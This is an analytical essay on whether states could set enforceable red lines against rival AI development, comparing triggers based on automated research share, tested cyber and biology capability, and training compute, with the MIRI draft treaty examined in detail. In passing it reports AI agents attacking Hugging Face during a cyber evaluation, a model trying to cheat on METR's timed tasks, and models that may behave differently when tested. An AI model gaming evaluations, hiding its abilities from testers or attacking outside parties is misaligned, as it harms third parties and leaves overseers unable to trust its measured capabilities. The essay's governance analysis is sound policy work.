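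Anthropic's model Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March. By August more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

A foreign government that wanted to stop Anthropic short of a recursion could have chosen any of several points.

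| Possible trigger | Anthropic in August 2026 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI does large parts of most research under close direction | Crossed: over 90% at this level or higher | Forbids what a leading company already does every day |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | Just crossed, at 26% | Nothing separates 25% from 24% |
| AI leads 90% | Not crossed | Research may already be many times faster |
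| AI completes any research task alone | Not crossed | One trivial task would count |
| AI does all research alone | Not crossed | Leaves the least time, and a nominal supervisor avoids it |

Between February and August the share rose by about four percentage points a month. No government would plausibly attack American data centres over a four-point rise, and the same would be true of the next one. Nuclear red lines also face this problem of small steps, but physicists can calculate how much work remains to enrich uranium from 5 percent to 90. No comparable calculation exists for AI research, so a laboratory at 26 percent may have done more or less than a quarter of the work needed for full automation.

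The two published figures, 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August 2026, also fit very different forecasts of when Claude would lead 90 percent of the research. If its share keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will reach 90 percent about 15 months after August. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve instead. On such a curve, the ratio of research Claude leads to research it does not lead would grow by a constant factor each month, and its share would reach 90 percent five and a half months after August.

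OpenAI measures its own progress differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" on 6 September. Under human direction, it can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so by that count AI did about three-quarters of the hours. But people still set the priorities and judged the results, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

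A trigger set at half of all working hours would therefore put OpenAI over the line, while one set at AI leading half of the work might not. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and describes it as working under human supervision, so the company could reach that goal without crossing a line set at fully autonomous research.

### How long would a rival have?

Abecassis regards the deployment of AI capable of a recursion as the last moment at which a state could react. He worries that breakout, the time from permitted activity to the forbidden result, could be very short. A government might see only automated software development and soon afterwards face a cyberweapon that could disable its nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks, while they themselves estimate months to years.

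The length of the interval depends on whether the feedback sustains itself. Suppose AI begins to do all AI research, the first doubling of its ability takes six months, and a rival would find four doublings intolerable. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Length of each further doubling | Total for four doublings | Time left after the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
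| Half as long as the one before | 11 months | 5 months |
| The same | 24 months | 18 months |
| A quarter longer than the one before | 35 months | 29 months |

After six months the three cases look identical. In the fastest case, a government could tell what was happening when a second doubling came in the ninth month, which would leave it just over two months to act. A government that waits to learn which case it faces may therefore lose its chance to act, but if it assumes the worst, it may attack a project that would have slowed down by itself.

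The doublings get shorter only if better AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down. Bottlenecks may also slow progress. OpenAI expects the main ones to be the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says computing power already limits progress and may limit it more in future.

AI researchers disagree about which case is realistic. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked for a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

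Sixteen of the researchers interviewed, however, gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found through papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, and 14 percent agreed to take part, so the results can't be treated as a poll of the profession. People who already took the subject seriously may have been more willing to participate. The interviews also took place a year before Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures, and some of the doubters may have changed their minds since.

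### What outsiders could see

Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, but automated AI research gives them little to measure physically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. Even insiders find the speedup hard to judge. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used.

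Espionage might provide some of the evidence. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records that included messages on Slack, an office chat service. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A foreign intelligence service could then read the same records and produce its own estimate. But MIRI warns that inferring foreign developers' opinions from stolen material adds more uncertainty, and the developers themselves often fail to predict what their next model will be able to do.

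Of the 20 interviewed researchers who clearly addressed whether companies would release AI capable of research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. The most common reason given by those who expected internal use was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors.

A threat of sabotage would give laboratories another reason to hide or understate their progress. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress in public. If a foreign government announced that it would attack at 50 percent, a laboratory at 45 percent could stop publishing or rate doubtful tasks one level lower. Enforcement led to the loss of inspectors in Iran, but with AI research, announcing a line might be enough to end voluntary disclosure.

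Watching the data centres from outside would not fill the gap. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power assigned to models of that class in one category of training fell by 59.2 percent. Work on other models absorbed about 85 percent of the reduction. By OpenAI's percentages, the total fell by only about 2 percent. A rival measuring heat or electricity by satellite would have missed the change, so it could not have known from those measurements whether a company had stopped or started forbidden work.

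Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, and they hope that AI inspectors could eventually check a project without exposing its secrets. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, and under this plan it would gain the means to detect violations only after the threat had worked. He thinks the only solution might be to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would have no clear precedent and would carry more risk of war.

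AI companies may accept outside monitors without being threatened. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic intends to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could tell whether a human supervisor was really supervising, but Beijing might not believe them because an American company had invited them.

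### A precise line or a vague one

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with implementing them. The question was broader than MAIM's, because the study defined a red line as a limit that should prompt a major response from developers or governments, which includes ordinary regulation. Almost all the researchers favoured greater transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked.

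The central difficulty, according to a forecasting researcher, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A rule that AI may lead no more than 50 percent of research is precise, but a laboratory could break it while progressing slowly or obey it while progressing quickly. A rule against AI that improves itself faster than people can control describes the danger much better, but nobody could say on a given day whether a laboratory had broken it. One interviewee at a leading company expected any threshold set now to look silly later, because AI might pass it without much happening.

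This trade-off mostly doesn't apply to enriched uranium, because the amounts inspectors measure closely track how much work remains. In AI research, the quantities companies can count, such as code, hours and shares of tasks, are only loosely related to the result a rival fears.

In their best-known statement, scientists settled the trade-off in favour of generality. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued the statement in Beijing. Field and colleagues quote it as follows: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This addresses the fear of an AI that escapes its makers, but it would do little for a state that fears its rival, because the rival's government could approve recursive self-improvement and still comply.

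Another problem with Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of vague lines is that a recursion is harder to see than the acts it is compared to. Their main example is a cyberattack on the power grid, and Delaney adds Russian aircraft near NATO territory, where nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down. In both cases the limit is vague but the act is visible, so each side can see how the other responds and adjust. A recursion happens inside a company, so the rival may not know how far the company has gone, and the company may not know how much the rival has seen.

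Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that in the worst case early sabotage could itself show where the line is. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert attacks partly because training runs fail unpredictably anyway, which hides the cause. A laboratory that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate, so it is hard for the same attack to be both deniable and a warning.

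### Whether a state would enforce it

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined laboratory. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. In war games Abecassis has observed, Americans and Chinese often sabotage each other's projects, which slows both sides without stopping them. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney reports the opposite view, that computing power is still concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to destroy.

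Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can help even if it only delays a rival. A rival that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. They also argue that if it fortifies its data centres while refusing inspections, it confirms its hostile intentions. But the threat itself gives a rival a reason to fortify, as it gave Iran a reason to bury its plants, so fortification proves little about intentions.

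Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, instead of making threats. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other's programmes, keep its own AI competitive and make its society harder to damage. The proposal depends on the transition being gradual, and Mazarr concedes that leaders who expected a sudden shift in power might still be tempted to strike.

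Mazarr sees little sign of that expectation so far. In an essay that predates the laboratories' figures of September 2026, he names no government that has declared autonomous research a red line. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as building the strongest model. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. They quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026, Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary.

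The United States has little reason to propose this trigger while Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies closest to setting it off. China has more reason, because it would suffer most if an American company achieved recursive self-improvement. But interviewees familiar with Chinese AI research told Field and colleagues that scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread in China. A government that does not expect recursive self-improvement to succeed is unlikely to risk a war to prevent it.

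## Would tested capability work as the trigger?

A government that doubts AI will ever improve itself may still fear a rival's AI that can hack into power stations or help design a pathogen, and it could draw its red line at those abilities. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a predetermined response is due. Setting one involves naming a harm, choosing tests as proxies for the ability to cause it, fixing a level, and specifying the response.

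OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) does all of this for cyberattacks. The harm is a large operation that does severe damage. OpenAI studied past attacks of this kind and found that each took three skills: finding exploitable flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it or avoid discovery. It tests each skill. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of text. CVE-Bench measures how reliably it can exploit real flaws in web applications, and Cyber Range measures whether it can complete a whole attack on a simulated network. A model reaches the level, called High, if it can remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up such operations. OpenAI responds with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its users.

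### Why test ability at all?

A rival fears what an AI can do, and testing the AI measures that more directly than counting the money, chips or staff used to build it. A red line set at a tested level of cyber ability would cover a small model that better training methods had made dangerous, while leaving out a weather-forecasting model of any size.

Thresholds can also separate one ability from another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical, the top level, for cyberattack, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI research. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released later in September 2026, High for cyberattack. A red line at Critical cyber ability would have applied to Astra but not to Sol or Luna.

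The only capability thresholds tried so far are in frameworks that companies wrote for themselves, and these are not red lines between states. The company that builds the model sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides what follows, which is normally a restriction on its own product, and it faces no threat from a rival. The frameworks can still show whether anyone is able to define such a line, notice when it is crossed and respond.

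### From High to Critical in seven months

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cyberattack capability. It reached OpenAI's passing mark on all three tests, but OpenAI considers this necessary, not sufficient, partly because nobody defends the simulated networks as they would a real one. In the system card, OpenAI therefore says it has no "definitive evidence" that the model crossed the threshold and is treating it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'", without that qualification. A rival waiting for a crossing would have had two conflicting accounts from the same company.

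OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent to treat as High. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, that model scored 87 percent and the newer one scored 90. If each made three attempts at 34 challenges, the difference is about three successes in 102, which could easily be chance. Cyber Range showed a clearer improvement, from 53 to 80 percent of scenarios.

The security company Irregular tested the same models on its own challenges, with these average success rates.

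| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on networks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every row. Irregular ran the models in different software, which may explain some of this. But a government with only Irregular's results would have had little reason to think that GPT-5.3-Codex was the model that crossed the threshold.

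The next crossing came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

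OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra is the first model to reach the Critical threshold. In the main trials, experts gave it a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser and could run commands on the computer, though this version lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

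Irregular's results were again more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so someone relying on Irregular's tests alone could have placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

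OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it Critical and 27 days after its first warning. In the meantime, it had delayed parts of the model's development, paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown both to Astra's test results and to the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown the threshold alone caused.

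The released model has limits on cyber work. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced tasks, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 2.4 percent of requests for a working exploit demonstration under ordinary access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue.

Crossing the threshold therefore changed who could use the ability but didn't remove it. Restricting access may be enough for a company worried about criminals among its customers. A foreign government would worry more about what OpenAI or the American government could do with the unrestricted model, which none of these measures takes away from them.

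### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

OpenAI lost a few weeks through its response. Anthropic had promised to give up more. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy paired capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. If the safeguards fell behind, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

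Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company explained that competition had grown and effective regulation was lacking. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Test results can also be too ambiguous to show whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic (2026) found preset levels of ability "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic treated doubtful cases as crossings and added safeguards, but it admits that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other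 companies to act. A state that wanted allies to support an attack over a crossed threshold would have the same difficulty.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the protections its policy required against chemical and biological misuse, at what it calls reasonable cost, and it has kept them. But it gave up the promise to stop without ever having had to keep it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but concedes that this "has not yet arisen". The company now offers to follow stricter recommendations when it can be confident that its competitors do the same.

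Anthropic's retreat is stronger evidence about self-restraint than about whether a rival would enforce a line, because nobody had threatened the company. It suggests that a state that voluntarily stops below a threshold will want to be released from that commitment once a competitor comes close. The burden of responding also affects how decision-makers read doubtful evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic treated uncertain results as crossings when this meant adding a layer of safeguards, while Reagan gave Pakistan the benefit of the doubt when finding a crossing would have meant losing its help in Afghanistan.

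### What a rival government could know

In 2012, analysts could forecast months ahead when Iran's uranium would reach Netanyahu's line. OpenAI, by contrast, learned that Astra might be Critical from a few days of tests, when the model already existed. Foreign governments learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce it. By then, an attack on a data centre could not reliably have removed the ability, because a trained model is a set of files its owner can copy. A red line at the feared ability would therefore come too late, as one at a finished weapon does.

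A government could gain time by drawing the line at a lower level. In OpenAI's case, High came almost seven months before Critical. But nobody could have calculated that interval in February the way physicists calculate how much enrichment work remains.

A test can also miss ability that is already there. OpenAI describes its results as a "lower bound", since further training, better prompts, longer runs or additional tools might bring out more. Persistence alone can make a large difference. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

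1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Whether a model passes a capability test depends partly on how many attempts it gets. On the February version of Cyber Range, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass only 15 percent of the time, so testers would probably record a failure. A state that could make 200 attempts with the same model would have an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, uranium enriched to 60 percent stays at that level unless its owner enriches it further, which requires centrifuges that inspectors can look for. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

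The scoring rules can determine which side of the line a model falls on. One of OpenAI's biology tests covers practical laboratory problems, and a score of 80 percent serves as a warning. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, but it refused many questions because OpenAI had trained it to. Counting the refusals as correct answers raises the score to 90 percent. OpenAI uses the higher figure to avoid underestimating the model, but a developer that wanted to stay below a foreign government's line could report the lower one.

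METR (2026) had a worse version of this problem in June, when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model had tried to cheat on some of the tasks, and the result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of attempts to cheat | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
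|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these values robust. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. A red line at 24 hours would lie above the first estimate, below the other two, and inside both published intervals. By contrast, the instruments inspectors use to measure uranium enrichment work as well at 90 percent as at 20.

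Developers can write harder tests, but then what counts as crossing the threshold keeps changing. By September OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag tests and CVE-Bench because its models had become too good at them. If two governments had written those tests into an agreement in February, they would have needed to renegotiate it within seven months. Anthropic said in its July 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

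### One improvement, several thresholds

A centrifuge plant makes only one thing of strategic value, enriched uranium, but AI developers usually improve many abilities together. One new model could therefore cross several thresholds at once, and a rival would have to decide which of them, if any, justified a response. OpenAI's August warning about Astra mentioned rapid gains in both coding and cyberattack, which draw on the same skills. Defenders also need a model that can write exploits, so that they can check whether a flaw is serious. A state can give up weapons-grade uranium and keep reactor fuel, but it could not easily give up the ability to carry out cyberattacks while keeping the ability to write and repair software.

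So far, though, models have not reached the thresholds at the same time. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were approaching High in biology. Eight months later it treated one as High in cyberattack, and Astra is still below High in AI research. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws, but the two scored almost the same (0.528 and 0.529) on a test of predicting which altered virus shells will package successfully. Progress has been uneven enough for separate thresholds to be useful, but a government could not count on it staying uneven.

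### Could outside testers supply the evidence?

Almost everything the public knows about Astra's abilities comes from OpenAI, which chose the tests, paid for them and published the results. OpenAI did not name the products Astra had broken into or explain how it did so, with good reason, since others might use that information. A foreign government therefore cannot repeat the most important trials.

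Independent evaluators could close some of this gap, and several already work with the companies. Irregular and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before its release. In August OpenAI also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test it. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and in September the company also promised embedded evaluators. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

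These arrangements fall short of nuclear inspection. An IAEA inspector works for an international body under an agreement with the state, while the companies choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement. Irregular's results also show that competent outsiders may disagree with the developer about how close a model is to the line. The arrangements would give a rival better evidence, but not a measurement as clear as a weight of uranium.

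Two governments could agree on shared tests and each apply them to its own models, but developers can train a model on published questions. In one exercise on ExploitBench, a public test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a private set of newer flaws to avoid this. If one government kept the questions secret, the other would have to trust it, so a neutral body would probably need to hold them.

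That body would also need access to the unrestricted model, because safeguards hide much of what a model can do. SecureBio tested a version of Astra without the biology safeguards for this reason. An evaluator who can freely direct an unrestricted cyber model can already use it as a weapon, whereas a nuclear inspector who takes a dust sample from an enrichment hall does not gain the means to build a bomb. The test can also do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym.

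A developer could still offer evaluators a weaker model and hide its strongest one, much as a state can show inspectors its declared plants while running a secret one. Embedded staff would be more likely to notice this than outsiders who receive a model for a few weeks, but they would not see a model that another company or a government laboratory was building.

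## Would training compute work as the trigger?

A laboratory can keep its strongest model away from evaluators, but it needs many specialised chips to train one. A government could therefore set its red line at training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

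Training compute is the closest match in AI to uranium enrichment. Like separative work in enrichment, it measures work that comes before the dangerous result. It also requires equipment that few firms can supply (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced designs.

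Inspectors can weigh uranium years after a plant has enriched it, but a finished model is a file with no reliable record of how many operations were used to train it. To verify that number, inspectors would have to monitor the chips during the training run, or check the developer's records by repeating part of the training.

In its critique of MAIM (deterrence by sabotage), MIRI recommended earlier red lines that outsiders could monitor, such as the concentration of computing power in data centres. Its staff published a draft treaty based on that idea in November 2025.

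### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show their code and data to inspectors and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

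The draft also limits hardware, which it measures against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared sites under constant monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

Article XII covers enforcement. A party with credible evidence that anyone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state what it is attacking and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate. The article also rules out regime change and requires the attacks to end once the coalition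 has verified that the threat is over, an assurance that Iran did not have in 2026.

Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence. Governments would not have to judge intentions, but the assumption would also apply to a company that trained a translation model slightly over the limit.

The draft treaty would make it procedurally easier for the United States or China to attack a suspected data centre in the other's territory than to inspect it. A short-notice inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The council would start with only those two countries, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under Article XII, neither could veto an attack, which the council would review only afterwards.

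### Why so low a line?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low, at 10^24 FLOP, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They expect models trained below the limit to be safe with the methods of 2025, and they want a margin in case methods improve. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

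The 16-chip limit is a compromise. A higher limit would make it easier to do a banned training run outside the monitored sites, and a lower one would require governments to find equipment that is very easy to hide.

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would have large drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone, and they regard even a 10 percent chance of that as intolerable. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. A government that considers the danger remote would have little reason to accept the same drawbacks.

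Other proposals set the ban at different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a limit: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The highest is a thousand times the lowest. By comparison, the proposed cut to the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium was by a factor of about eight.

### The lines already in law

Existing laws use compute thresholds too, but developers who cross one face paperwork and testing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises these laws as they stood in May 2026.

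| Threshold | Source | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | A ban, backed in the last resort by force |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Safety evaluations, and tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Duties to publish information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | A report to the federal government; no longer in force |

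Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Both are above the European threshold and below the Californian one, and the GPT-5 estimate is 66 times the limit in MIRI's draft.

The laws show that governments can write a compute threshold into binding rules, but they are little evidence of whether one would hold between rivals. A company that crosses the European threshold has to test its model, which it might have done anyway, so it gains little by hiding the crossing. A company or state that expected an air strike for crossing a threshold would have much more reason to lie about how much compute it had used.

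### A data centre as a threshold state

The time needed to reach a compute threshold is the number of operations divided by the speed of the chips. The figures below are calculated this way, assuming that each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and that training uses half of this capacity.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 years | 40 years | 396 years |
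| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. With or without it, an owner of 16 chips would find a banned run slow and impractical, which is the draft's aim.

A commercial cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the training compute limit in under six hours. Like the nuclear plants of a threshold state such as Japan, it is lawful, mostly civilian and very close to producing the forbidden result. No government could detect the breach, decide how to respond and act in that time. The draft therefore relies on prevention. Inspectors approve each larger run before it begins, and the owner must switch off the chips if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing.

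The low compute line gives warning if the danger lies much higher. Suppose superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 231 days to do that much computation and would cross the line on the first day, leaving more than seven months to stop the training run. If the danger began at 10^25 FLOP, only about two days would remain.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this breakout time is too short. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more, but people would then lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and monitor them. The JCPOA similarly left Iran some centrifuges but kept breakout at a year. To keep a cluster a year away from 10^24 FLOP, negotiators would have to limit it to about 63 chips.

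### A line that sinks

The amount of compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls every year as developers find better training methods and data. A fixed limit on compute therefore permits more capable models as time passes. A limit on uranium enrichment does not weaken in this way, because the physics of enrichment does not change.

Estimates of how fast the required compute falls vary widely. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that it fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes later stages, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual fall for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a several-fold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that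 relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

The next table, also arithmetic, shows what each rate would do to a line at 10^24 FLOP in two years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today's compute for the best model the line would then permit | Where the line would have to move to stay as strict | Time for 16 H100s to reach the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
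| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 161 days |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^22 | 14 days |
| 16-fold | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 6 days |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 10 hours |

At the slowest rate, governments could keep the line useful by lowering it every year or so. At the fastest, a model that now needs more compute than even the loosest proposals allow could be trained legally within two years by anyone with 16 chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives the same range of 3 to 60, describes the end point as the time when a dangerous model can be trained on a single consumer graphics card and controls on compute would probably stop working.

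The highest rates are the least certain. Commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, one reader found it plausible that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen 16-fold to 26-fold, but thought this overstated the underlying progress. The usual method is to look for newer models that match older ones with less compute, but a newer model may match an older one on the benchmark and still be worse at other tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses this method to check its own estimates.

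Some algorithmic improvements help only large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. A developer confined to small runs might miss gains like this, so a cap on compute could slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would slow this progress dramatically.

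One remedy is to keep adjusting the compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Regulators would then use capability tests to set the threshold, but would not have to rely on those tests alone to show that someone had crossed it. MIRI's draft treaty lets the director-general change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council must approve the change. However, frequent changes would make the threshold harder to communicate, and a training run that a laboratory began lawfully could become grounds for an attack.

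The draft's main remedy is to ban the research itself, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider this one necessary, partly because progress can come in sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress.

A research ban brings back the difficulty of seeing inside a laboratory, which a compute line was supposed to avoid. Scher and colleagues would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. They think this is feasible for large projects because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests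 that inspectors also read the code of declared training runs to look for new methods. Someone who had made a secret discovery would want to use it on the large, monitored clusters, where inspectors might find it.

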